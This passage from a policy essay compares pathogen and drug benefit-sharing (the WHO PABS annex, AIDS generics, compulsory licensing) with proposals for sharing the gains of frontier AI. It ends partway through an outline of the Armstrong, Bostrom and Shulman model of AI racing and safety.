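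The system doesn't exist yet. Article 12 left most of the details to an annex, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they were still aiming for May 2027 when their ninth meeting ended in November. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so the home government of several of the largest manufacturers is outside the talks.

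*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, a tracking code for each sample and its genetic sequence, and binding contracts. They differ on who holds the samples and data, and on when a user becomes bound by a contract.

Under the Africa Group's "federated" model, countries or regions would keep control of their samples and raw data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access. The European Union's "hybrid" model would build on existing laboratories and databases and set different conditions for different users. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that a university laboratory doing early research shouldn't face the same obligations as a company selling a vaccine. They also say that users will get their samples elsewhere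 if the terms are too demanding.

More than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025 and want a fixed text that every manufacturer would sign. Under the alternative, the annex would set minimum requirements and the WHO would negotiate with each manufacturer afterwards. A small team of WHO lawyers would then face the legal departments of large drug companies, perhaps in the middle of an outbreak.

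The parties also disagree about outbreaks that never become pandemics. The 20% target applies only once there is a pandemic emergency. For the lower level of emergency, which the WHO declared for mpox in 2024, Article 12 requires only "options" for access. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' position, reports that some developed countries want samples of the pathogens behind such outbreaks but won't commit to sharing products. Many countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen, but others want to assess the risk first, because a virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate threat to people.

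### Whether vaccines should depend on samples

The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the developing countries' position a "transactional approach" that is unlikely to get good results (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*). Indonesia, which now speaks for a group of 33 countries, replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

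Some international lawyers reject the trade on different grounds. They want poorer countries to get more vaccine, but they think tying it to samples will fail in an emergency. Suppose one country sends its samples within a day and another sends none. If the WHO distributes vaccine by need, the first country gets no more for cooperating, so the promise of vaccine gives it no reason to share. If the WHO rewards the first country instead, it penalises countries without the laboratories to find a virus, which are often the poorest. The trade also makes governments and companies that all want to stop the disease bargain as buyers and sellers, which takes time. These critics would use separate systems for sharing samples and distributing medicines, both based on solidarity.

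A country's bargaining power may also disappear quickly. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* gives an example from 2016, when Brazil's laws on biological resources held up access to samples of the Zika virus, which can cause severe birth defects. The negotiations with Brazil no longer mattered once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could easily collect it themselves.

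James Love, who proposed the original patent pool for HIV drugs, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that tracing which company used which sample may be impractical, and that restricting access to samples gets in the way of research. Every manufacturer needs a government's approval to sell its vaccine, so he suggests that governments could instead make sharing benefits a condition of that approval, or of buying the vaccine, wherever the company got its information.

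Defenders of the link between sharing pathogens and sharing benefits point to what happened during COVID-19. Masisi and Weinstein (2026), in *An Equitable Pandemic Agreement is a Global Public Good*, recall that scientists in Botswana identified the Omicron variant in late 2021 and shared their findings. Within days, other countries closed their borders to travellers from the region. Masisi, who was Botswana's president at the time, and Weinstein, who heads the AIDS Healthcare Foundation, object that the duty to share pathogens is becoming mandatory while rich countries try to keep the duty to share medicines weak. They want the terms settled before the next crisis because nobody negotiates fairly during one. Pakistan's delegate responded to the point about alternative sources by saying that a sample being available somewhere isn't the same as having timely and lawful access to it (Cullinan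 (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

The critics are right that a single country gains little by sending a sample if medicines go to whoever needs them most. But the developing countries are bargaining as a group, offering a system in which all of them share samples quickly in return for contracts that would protect all of them. The Zika episode is a good argument for signing those contracts before an outbreak, because the countries lose their leverage soon afterwards. Love's proposal would probably be easier to enforce, but the governments with the most power over approval and sales are those with the largest markets, and many of them now resist binding terms.

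### What countries without frontier developers can offer

To make a similar trade in AI, countries without frontier developers would need something that the developers or their governments want. Several things might qualify, and some would give a country much more bargaining power than others.

| What a country could offer | Why frontier developers or states might want it | What limits its bargaining power |
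|---|---|---|
| Adherence to safety rules | Developers couldn't escape regulation by moving there | Matters little if the country has no large data centres |
| Help with export controls | Smugglers route restricted chips through third countries | Smugglers can switch to another route |
| Data | Models need text, speech and medical records from more places | The country can't take back data it has handed over |
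| Minerals | Chips, batteries and power lines require them | Buyers can open other mines, though this takes years |
| Energy and land | Data centres need a lot of power quickly | Many countries compete to host them |
| Markets | Users bring revenue and influence | Small, poor markets bring little of either |

Data is the closest equivalent to virus samples. A country with few written records in its main language could offer a developer speech recordings in exchange for free access to any model trained on them. But the developer may find enough speech online, and once it has the recordings, the country has nothing left to withhold. The country would do better to release the recordings in stages, or to offer something the developer needs continually, such as doctors to check its model's medical answers.

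The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but it can't easily see what happens to chips in other countries. Another government could help enforce these export controls by letting inspectors confirm that chips are still in the data centre that bought them. This help has the advantage of being continuous, so the government could withdraw it if the promised benefits failed to arrive. Helping would be risky, though, because China may be that government's largest trading partner.

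A country that hosts a data centre gains power after the deal, because the company can't move the building. Companies know this, so they may ask for guarantees before they build, or choose a country whose government they already trust. A country can also use its minerals to attract investment. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and foreign companies built smelters there to keep their supply. But the chips in a data centre contain only small amounts of most metals, so a mining country would find it hard to stop AI development in particular.

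Some of the places with the most bargaining power are rich but have no leading AI developers of their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, so the Netherlands and Taiwan could ask a lot in return for their cooperation. Malawi has much greater need but much less to trade. Sharing benefits through bargains favors countries with more to offer, which is also why Brazil got far better drug prices than Honduras. The flu framework reduces this problem by collecting samples wherever the virus appears and sending vaccine wherever people need it, regardless of what each country contributed. An AI bargain could do the same if countries negotiated as a bloc, as African governments have done over pathogens, and shared the proceeds by need.

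### Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe, who was also lead author of the Windfall Clause, proposes a bargain between states. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and work together to stop countries outside the group from undercutting them, partly by controlling the supply of chips. A share of the benefits would give countries a reason to join and accept the rules, while the chip controls would put those that stay outside at a disadvantage.

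Kenya, for example, might join by licensing its large data centres and reporting where their chips are. In return, its hospitals could get cheap hosted access to frontier models, and its universities could get chips for research. If Kenya let someone ship the chips on to a banned buyer, it would lose both benefits. If the other members stopped providing access, Kenya could stop reporting. The reaction of states left outside is less certain, particularly if China were one of them.

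The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. It led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the trade explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, and other members promised to help them use nuclear energy peacefully. Nearly every country has joined, which suggests that such a bargain can attract wide support. But many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept the promise they made in the treaty to pursue disarmament.

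Michel Justen has proposed a bargain that relies more on money. The United States would promise other countries part of the financial gains from advanced AI, partly to win their support for US-led international rules. Timing is again the drawback, because the United States wants cooperation now, while the largest gains may be years away and a later Congress could refuse to pay. Regular payments from the start would give other countries more reason to believe the promise.

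*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere, combines these approaches. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework is based on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also describes what countries need before they can use what they receive.

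The framework sensibly includes limits on dangerous capabilities. If governments agree on a sharing plan first and leave security for later, security officials may veto it. But these limits conflict with the aim of sharing technology, because the more technology a country receives, and the better its engineers become at modifying it, the less a supplier can control what they do with it. The framework therefore needs to set out who decides which capabilities are too dangerous to share, and how.

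### When the shared product can do harm

In an AI bargain, the benefit itself can be dangerous. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also help a criminal find them. Medicines rarely raise this problem. A government that receives AIDS drugs can waste them or sell them abroad, but it can't use them to attack its neighbours. In the pathogen bargain, the danger comes from the virus samples that countries provide, not the vaccines they receive, which are harmless by comparison. The samples could help someone make a weapon, so Article 12 requires the system to respect rules on biosecurity and export control.

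Nuclear technology is a closer precedent in this respect. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. Suppliers then tightened their export rules, which made civilian nuclear technology harder to get, even for countries that hadn't broken any promises.

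AI models are harder to track than reactors. An inspector can visit a reactor and weigh its fuel, but someone can copy a model's weights without removing the original. Even an honest recipient government could lose the weights to a thief. The risk therefore depends more on what the government receives than on its intentions. Money carries almost no such risk, and a narrow tool that reads X-rays carries little. Hosted access to a general model carries more, and the weights of the newest model carry the most.

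Security can also be an excuse for withholding a model. A developer that wants to protect its sales, or a government that wants to keep its lead, has reason to call a model too dangerous to share even if it isn't, and outsiders can't easily check. One useful test is to compare the model with those people can already download. Withholding it from a health ministry makes nobody much safer if a public open-weight model would give an attacker nearly the same help. The case for caution is much stronger when the model can do something that no public model can.

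Refusing to share frontier models also carries a security risk. Attackers will use whatever models they can get, and a country without comparable tools will be slower to find and repair the flaws in its banks and power grid. A developer could reduce the risks of both sharing and refusing by giving vetted security teams in poorer countries early access to a model hosted on its own servers, for use only on systems those teams are responsible for. The teams would still need enough staff to fix the flaws they found, because a long list of unfixed flaws would mainly help anyone who stole it.

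### Rival offers and dependence

Countries without frontier developers now have more than one possible partner. Chinese companies publish strong open-weight models for free. China is also promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which China wants to host in Shanghai. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, put forward access for "trusted partners" in 2026.

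These offers create different kinds of dependence. A country that downloads a Chinese model relies on the developer only for new versions, though it probably needs foreign chips to run the one it has. A "trusted partner" could get stronger models sooner, along with help from the supplier's engineers, but usually through hosted access that the supplier can end. The supplier also decides who counts as trusted. It could reasonably withdraw that status from a government that leaked a model, but it could also do so because it disliked the government's vote at the United Nations.

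India's nuclear programme shows how a supplier can use such dependence. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the Tarapur power station, near Mumbai. In 1978, after India had carried out a nuclear test, Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that didn't accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel. The United States saw this as a reasonable way to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, while India saw it as a breach of contract. France took over the supply in 1982, which kept the power station running and weakened the American pressure.

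A supplier needs to be able to withdraw access to enforce safety rules, but if it can do so at will, it can demand almost anything. An agreement could limit this power by listing the grounds for cutting off access, such as a proven leak or a refusal to allow inspections, and by letting an independent panel decide whether the supplier has proved them. It could also require several months' notice except in an emergency. A hospital, for example, would then have time to switch to another model if it had kept its records in a form other systems could read and had already tested a replacement.

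## How drug companies resisted, and what changed their position

A supplier that can cut off access can use that power against a government that tries to force its prices down, as drug companies did from the late 1990s on. They also sued, lobbied over treaties and asked their home governments to apply trade pressure. They eventually accepted cheap generics in most of the poorest countries but conceded much less where they expected to make money.

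### The lawsuit against South Africa

In 1997 South Africa passed a law to make medicines cheaper. The law promoted generics and more competition in public purchasing, according to UN News' *AIDS*. It also allowed parallel importing, which means buying a patented drug from a country where the patent holder sells it for less. Early in 1998 the drug companies' trade association and its members sued the government. 't Hoen and colleagues count 41 companies, while reports from the end of the case give the number as 39.

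The companies argued that the law violated both the South African constitution and TRIPS. The United States and the European Union supported them and pressed South Africa to repeal the law, according to *Making Markets for Merit Goods* (Kapstein and Busby, 2010). No court ruled on the claim, but the case kept the law from taking effect for three years.

By early 2001 the suit had become a public relations disaster for the companies. The Treatment Action Campaign, a South African movement of people with HIV and their supporters, joined the case on the government's side and argued that outdated patent law was keeping essential drugs from patients in public hospitals. Walgate suggests in *AIDS drugs manufacturers drop case* that evidence about pricing may have been a turning point, because it indicated that the companies had no economic basis for their prices.

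On 19 April 2001 the companies dropped the case and agreed to pay the government's costs. In return, South Africa promised to apply the law in line with WTO rules. California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the government had been willing to promise this for years, but the industry had insisted it wasn't enough. The companies gained almost nothing beyond the delay. Kapstein and Busby call the suit "hugely counterproductive" because it set off a worldwide campaign against the industry. Seven months later, WTO members adopted the Doha declaration on public health.

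South African patients didn't get treatment straight away. The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug firms yield to cry of the poor* (2001) quotes a leader of the Treatment Action Campaign saying that the group's next task was to persuade the country's own government to provide the drugs. Some officials still disputed that the drugs worked, and the government didn't approve a national treatment programme until November 2003.

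### Trade pressure on Thailand

Thailand strengthened its patent law in 1992 under American pressure, eight years before TRIPS required it to. In 2003 it promised AIDS treatment to everyone who needed it. Efavirenz, one of the drugs it wanted to use, was under patent, and two years of talks with Merck brought no price cut. The government licensed a generic version in November 2006. It licensed a second AIDS treatment and a heart drug in January 2007, and four cancer drugs a year later.

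The second AIDS treatment was Abbott's Kaletra. In March 2007 Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new drugs in Thailand, including a version of Kaletra that didn't need refrigeration, which is useful in a hot country. Later that year the US government moved Thailand to its Priority Watch List of countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers seriously inadequate. The US accepted that Thailand had the right to issue licences but complained of a lack of transparency. On 1 July it also announced the end of duty-free access for Thai gold jewellery, flat-screen televisions and a type of plastic.

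*Government use licenses in Thailand* (Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues, 2011) describes how the Thai government held out. The government published its legal reasoning and asked the WHO for a review, which many people read as confirming that the licences were lawful. It also invited the patent holders to offer prices within 5% of generic prices. Only Novartis made an acceptable offer, to give its leukaemia drug imatinib free to patients below a generous income limit, and Thailand suspended its licence for the drug. Two of the four researchers had helped carry out the policy, so the paper is partly an insiders' account.

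*Government use licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues, 2011) projected that over five years, 84,158 more patients would get one of the seven drugs and the benefit to society would be $132 million. Nearly half of these patients would get the heart drug, which added only about three weeks of healthy life per person compared with aspirin alone. Efavirenz accounted for half of the financial benefit. The projections came from a research programme within Thailand's health ministry, and the researchers collected their data before generic cancer drugs had arrived.

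Thailand's exports of the three products to the United States fell, but its total exports rose, and the researchers found no link between the licences and foreign investment. They also found no evidence for the common belief that the United States ended duty-free access because of the licences. The retaliation therefore seems to have harmed Thailand less than critics feared. A smaller country that depended more on one export might have suffered more. *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision* reports that countries reliant on powerful trading partners remained reluctant to use their rights.

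### Treaty terms stricter than TRIPS

A rich country can also ask for stronger patent rules in a trade agreement, in return for better access to its market. Critics call such terms "TRIPS-plus". 't Hoen and colleagues list several:

- Patent extensions add years to the 20-year minimum.
- Data exclusivity bars the drug regulator from relying on the original company's trial results for a set period, so a generic company must repeat the trials or wait.
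- Patent linkage stops the regulator from approving a generic while the original company claims a patent on the drug.
- Stricter border rules let customs officers hold up generics, sometimes by confusing them with counterfeits.

Jordan accepted data exclusivity in a trade agreement with the United States that took effect in 2001. Oxfam, a charity that campaigns for generics, examined 103 medicines launched in Jordan since then that had no patent there, and reported in *All Costs, No Benefits* (2007) that at least 79% had no generic competitor because of data exclusivity. The example shows how a company can keep out competitors without a patent.

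Some treaties also let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. *The potential impact of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* considers what would happen if Thailand joined that agreement, a trade pact among Pacific countries. Thailand could still issue compulsory licences, but a drug company might claim compensation for one. No company had brought such a claim, though Eli Lilly had used arbitration to challenge a Canadian patent ruling. A small health ministry might give up a licence to avoid the legal costs.

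### Lobbying against the COVID-19 waiver

After India and South Africa proposed waiving intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products, drug company executives wrote to President Biden in March 2021 asking him to oppose the waiver. Two months later, his administration nevertheless supported a waiver for vaccines. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, replied in an open letter that Pfizer's vaccine needed 280 materials and components from 19 countries, and that a waiver would lead inexperienced manufacturers to compete for the same scarce supplies.

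Germany also opposed the waiver, arguing that production capacity and quality standards were the real limits. WTO members took 20 months to agree on a much narrower measure. It's hard to say how much of the delay was due to lobbying, since governments with large drug industries had their own reasons to object.

Bourla was right that materials were short in early 2021. But a shortage is a reason to plan production together, and the main vaccine makers had also declined to join the WHO's pool for sharing know-how.

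### The case for exclusivity

In all these disputes the companies and their supporters relied on much the same argument:

1. Exclusivity pays for research. Kyle and McGahan (2011), in *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS*, cite an estimate that a new drug cost $400 million to $500 million on average in the 1990s, and note that many projects fail. A government that overrides a patent helps today's patients, but it may deprive future patients of a drug that nobody will develop.
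2. Cheap copies leak. If traders resell them in rich countries, the company loses the sales that pay for the research. It will then stop offering low prices anywhere.
3. Weak health systems are the real obstacle. Where there are no clinics, laboratories or trained staff, even free drugs reach few people, and patients who take them irregularly may develop resistant infections.

If all three are true, overriding patents in poor countries does little good now and considerable harm later. The argument doesn't require companies to be generous, or even honest about their costs. It also covers people who will fall ill in 20 years and can't campaign for themselves today.

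### Testing the research argument

There is good evidence that exclusivity encourages research when the buyers are rich. Kyle and McGahan cite work showing that a 1983 American law, which gave companies longer protection for rare-disease treatments, led to more such drugs. They also cite an estimate that 10% more demand in an area of medicine is associated with 5% to 8% more research spending.

The same estimate suggests that a company loses little incentive to do research when it gives up a small market. If a poor region provides 1% of a drug's sales, losing those sales would reduce research by less than 1%. The loss would matter more for a disease found only in poor countries, because the company would have no other sales. ITIF (2015), a Washington think tank that supports strong patents, argues that incentives are critical because many diseases common in developing countries lack good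 treatments.

Kyle and McGahan tested whether TRIPS patents encouraged research. Because countries introduced these patents at different times and suffer from different diseases, the researchers could check whether companies began more clinical trials for a disease as the countries most affected by it started granting patents. Trials increased for diseases common in high-income countries, but the researchers found no increase for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. They conclude that even with a patent, sales in poor countries are too small to repay the cost of development.

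The data ended in 2006, only a year after the last deadline for countries such as India, so a response could have come later. Still, some drug company executives have said much the same thing. According to *Profits First, Health Second*, when India licensed a generic version of Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib, Bayer's chief executive, Marijn Dekkers, said, "We did not develop this product for the Indian market". Daniel Vasella, while head of Novartis, said that for-profit companies couldn't be expected to produce new drugs for developing countries and that this would need a different system.

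Patents in poor countries may also bring existing drugs to market sooner. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, by Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, covers the timing of launches of 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. After a decade, 45% of the drugs had gone on sale in ten countries or fewer. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt 12 years after its American approval.

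By one estimate, a country that moved from no product patents to long ones would cut the delay before a new drug arrives by about 55%, so a drug that would have taken six years would take a little under three. Strong price controls lengthened the delay by about 25%, or by more than 80% under a method that accounts for the fact that slow launches may have led governments to change their policies. Both effects were as large in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones.

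The likely reason is that introducing a drug in each country means paying to run local trials, win approval and teach doctors to use it. A company has less reason to do this if competitors can then sell the same drug without those costs. This is the best evidence for patents in poor countries, and campaigners seldom discuss it. But a drug counts as launched even if only a few rich patients can afford it. With AIDS drugs, donors and the WHO paid for much of the testing, training and distribution, so generics could spread without a patent holder to introduce the drugs.

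Companies also sometimes refuse to work with a government that limits their prices. In 1989 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring reasonable prices for drugs that came out of its research partnerships. Think Global Health reports that the agency dropped the rule in 1995 after concluding that companies were avoiding the partnerships. In July 2025 it adopted a milder rule. A company that licenses one of the agency's patents must submit a plan for giving patients broad access, including in poorer countries, and can lose the licence if it doesn't follow the plan.

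### Testing the claims about leaks and clinics

The leakage of discounted drugs from Africa back to Europe was a real problem. In 2002 Belgian customs investigators found that traders had diverted at least three million doses of GlaxoSmithKline's AIDS drug Combivir, according to *Cost price drugs for developing countries are found in Belgian pharmacies* (Dyer, 2002). The company had sold the doses for Africa at about $0.78 each, and European pharmacies were selling them for $5.94. *Profiteers undermine preferential pricing and make millions diverting cheap drugs* (McKerrow) describes 28 shipments that were back in Europe within three weeks of reaching African airports. GlaxoSmithKline had charged about $3 million for drugs that would have sold for $18 million in Europe.

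According to PharmaTimes, the company estimated that up to a quarter of its discounted AIDS drugs were diverted that year. In response, it kept the discounts but made the discounted tablets red and their packaging harder to counterfeit. A European pharmacist could sell the diverted pills without arousing suspicion because they were the company's own products. An unapproved Indian generic would have been harder to pass off. Diversion was therefore a good reason to mark and track cheap drugs but not a strong one for withholding them.

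The claim about health systems was also partly true, since many countries lacked clinics and laboratories. But some people extended it to the patients themselves. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency USAID, told Congress in 2001 that many Africans didn't know what clocks were and so couldn't take pills on time. Brazil had been providing treatment since 1997, and by 2001 the charity Partners in Health was treating poor patients in Haiti. High prices also helped keep health systems weak, because a government had little reason to prepare clinics for drugs it couldn't buy.

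The argument for exclusivity is therefore a strong defence of patents in rich countries but a weak objection to generics in the poorest ones. Middle-income countries such as Brazil and Thailand are harder to judge. Drug sales there are large enough to affect research, but many patients can't afford the price a company would choose.

### What moved the companies

The political scientists Kapstein and Busby, whose research the Merck Foundation supported, have tried to explain why the AIDS campaign succeeded when so many others failed. They conclude that no single cause was enough. Diarrhoea, one of their examples, shows that great need and a known remedy don't by themselves make governments act. It killed 1.81 million people in 2004, compared with 1.51 million for AIDS, and experts agreed on a simple treatment, but no comparable movement formed.

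The order of events helps to separate the effects of public pressure and generic competition. Under the Accelerating Access Initiative of May 2000, companies offered to cut AIDS drug prices in developing countries by as much as 80%. Cipla made its first offer, $800 a year for a three-drug treatment, that September. So the companies had begun to make concessions before Cipla named a price, although they knew that Brazil was already making generics. But an 80% cut would have left a $10,000 treatment at $2,000. Branded prices fell below $1,000 only when companies had a competitor's price to match.

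Governments' legal powers mattered as well. Asked why Abbott had cut its AIDS drug prices in developing countries, its chief executive said, "Frankly, because it is required," explaining that governments would otherwise license Abbott's patents to others. After activists won a complaint to South Africa's competition authority, GlaxoSmithKline and Boehringer Ingelheim expanded their voluntary licences because the authority could act against them.

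Damage to a company's reputation is harder to measure, and the pressure often reached the company through another institution. Yale University held the patent on the AIDS drug stavudine and had licensed it to Bristol-Myers Squibb. In 2001 students and researchers, including those who had developed the drug, pressed Yale to change the licence, and the university renegotiated it so that developing countries could get generics. A university depends on the goodwill of its students and staff more than a drug company does.

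Activists also changed what politicians were willing to pay for. In the United States they built a coalition that ranged from left-wing AIDS groups to evangelical Christians. The preacher Franklin Graham and the singer Bono helped win over conservatives such as Senator Jesse Helms, a long-standing critic of foreign aid. The donor money that followed supported generic manufacturers. It also gave patent holders less reason to oppose treatment programmes, since governments might buy some of their drugs too.

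The companies could accept all this because they kept their prices in rich countries. Activists in the global campaign mostly asked for lower prices in poor countries and didn't target the American market. A demand for generics in the United States would have threatened the companies' main income, and they would have fought it much harder.

The evidence suggests that generic supply did most to lower the price, and that activists did most to get governments to buy generics and defend their right to do so, though Kapstein and Busby don't rank these causes precisely. Activists also needed officials who would act. The Thai proposal to license efavirenz stalled under a health minister who knew little about the subject, and it went ahead only after a new government appointed a minister who supported it.

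### What AI developers have argued

No government is known to have tried to force a frontier developer to share a model with poorer countries, so AI companies haven't yet faced anything like South Africa's law. They have mostly lobbied about copyright, chip exports and safety rules. Their conduct in those disputes gives some idea of how they might respond to such a law.

The drug companies fairly consistently wanted strong protection for inventions, but AI developers want strong protection for their own models and weak protection for the works they train on. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI argued that American companies would lose the AI race to China unless they were free to train on copyrighted material without permission. Yet OpenAI restricts distillation, which is the use of its models' outputs to train other models.

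These positions are compatible up to a point. A published book is open to any reader, while companies that distil a model often break a contract or hide who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. But AI companies have taken material improperly too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded, although the judge had ruled that training on books was lawful. Authors and AI developers both complain that copying reduces the reward for expensive work, and a developer that rejects this complaint from authors can't easily make it against Chinese competitors.

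AI developers disagree more than drug companies did, especially about open weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. A week later OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since 2019.

The AI companies have also split over regulation. In its submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, and in mid-2025 Congress considered banning such laws for ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the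 other side.

South Africa faced some 40 drug companies acting together, whereas AI developers are divided, and a government that wanted better terms might be able to exploit that. However, the developers have been fighting over how to regulate AI in the United States, and none of them set up a political fund to get models to people in poorer countries.

### Which arguments have real grounds

Outsiders can check whether a company's conduct fits its argument, even if they can rarely prove bad faith. GlaxoSmithKline said that cheap drugs were being diverted to other markets and changed the colour of its tablets, which fits a sincere concern. The companies in the South African case said that the law broke WTO rules, yet for years they rejected the government's promise to follow those rules. This suggests that they mainly wanted to stop the law.

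By this standard, developers have good reason to guard the weights of their most capable models. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security around Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Before OpenAI released its open models, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. A developer isn't using security as an excuse if it runs such a test, publishes the result and releases the model if it passes.

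A company's willingness to lose money over a restriction is also some evidence that it is sincere. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But the ban also made it harder for competitors to use or distil Claude, so Anthropic's commercial and security interests partly aligned.

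Security is a poor reason to refuse clinics a discount on hosted access. The developer already sells the same access to almost anyone with a payment card, and lowering the price for a hospital in Malawi wouldn't give the hospital any new capabilities. The developer might reasonably object on commercial grounds, such as that chips are scarce or that it would lose money.

An appeal to the race with China deserves more suspicion when it supports a policy that would save the company money. OpenAI's argument for free training data could justify an exemption from almost any costly rule. Licensing every work may still slow American developers down, but a government could address that by setting a standard fee for authors. A company concerned only about China should be willing to discuss such a fee.

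The argument that high prices pay for research applies to AI with the same limits as in medicine. Developers need income from rich customers to pay for the next model, but they would lose little of it by charging less in countries that now buy almost nothing, provided that customers in richer markets couldn't get the lower prices too.

### The missing patients

People with HIV knew that they needed treatment and would probably die without it. Some became experts on the drugs and the patents. In Thailand, campaigners challenged a Bristol-Myers Squibb patent in court and established that individuals could bring such cases. The company gave up the patent in 2003. Nobody has comparable standing to demand access to a frontier model. A farmer who would have earned more with better advice, or a pupil who would have learned faster with a good tutor, may never know that a model could have helped.

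Most groups that campaign about AI want something other than wider access. Authors and artists want payment for their work or control over it, safety campaigners want developers to slow down, and many workers want protection from automation. These groups are unlikely to form a coalition for access, because some of their members would oppose spreading frontier models more widely.

Kapstein and Busby (2013), in *Lessons for Other Campaigns*, set out five conditions that help a movement change a market: new suppliers can enter the market, campaigners have a persuasive moral case, they agree on a single demand, meeting that demand is cheap, and institutions exist to keep the change in place. The list is based mainly on the case of AIDS, so the conditions are hypotheses more than tested rules.

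AI meets the first condition fairly well, because open-weight models already compete with closed ones. Kapstein and Busby note in *AIDS Drugs For All* (2013) that experts considered the drug industry a hard target because patients couldn't switch to another product. Most chatbot users can switch in minutes, so a boycott would be easier to organise. The moral case is weaker than it was for AIDS, and there is no agreed demand. Campaigners might ask for cheaper subscriptions, open weights, shared chips or cash, each of which would help different people.

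Even in an open market, companies may make few medicines for patients who have little money, as happened with malaria. By 2012 the WHO had approved 25 malaria medicines for purchase by donors, compared with 299 for HIV. Kapstein and Busby observe that new producers could enter the malaria market but had little to compete for until the Global Fund began paying. Similarly, nobody needs a licence to build AI tools in languages whose speakers are mostly poor, but few companies expect to profit from them.

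A movement is more likely to form around a particular tool than around frontier AI in general. Tuberculosis patients, for example, could demand that every district hospital without a radiologist get X-ray screening software by a certain date. A health minister could work out the cost and be held to the deadline, and several companies could compete to supply the software.

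## Could sharing the gains slow an AI race?

Drug companies gave up income in poor countries mostly because governments, campaigners or competitors left them little choice. AI developers may have a motive of their own, because sharing could make the competition between them less dangerous. If the winner of a race to build very powerful AI had promised to share what it won, the losers would have less to fear, and everyone might take more care on the way. The argument has three premises:

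1. Developers cut corners on safety because losing to a rival would cost them a great deal.
2. If the winner shares its gains, losing costs less.
3. Rivals believe that the winner will keep its promise.

If all three are true, developers who promise to share should take fewer risks. The same reasoning applies to states, although a state may want things from the race that can't be shared afterwards.

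### How fear of losing affects safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the first premise into a small mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has five parts:

- Capability (c) is how good a team is at building AI. Each team starts with a random value between zero and some maximum.
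- Safety (s) is how much care the team takes, from 0 to 1. Each team chooses its own level.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Taking care therefore costs a team speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety makes no difference.
- Enmity (e) is what a team loses when a rival wins safely. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

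Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.8. Each team then values a rival's safe win at 0.2. The leader does best by setting its safety level to its lead divided by enmity, 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, which leaves a 62.5% chance of disaster.

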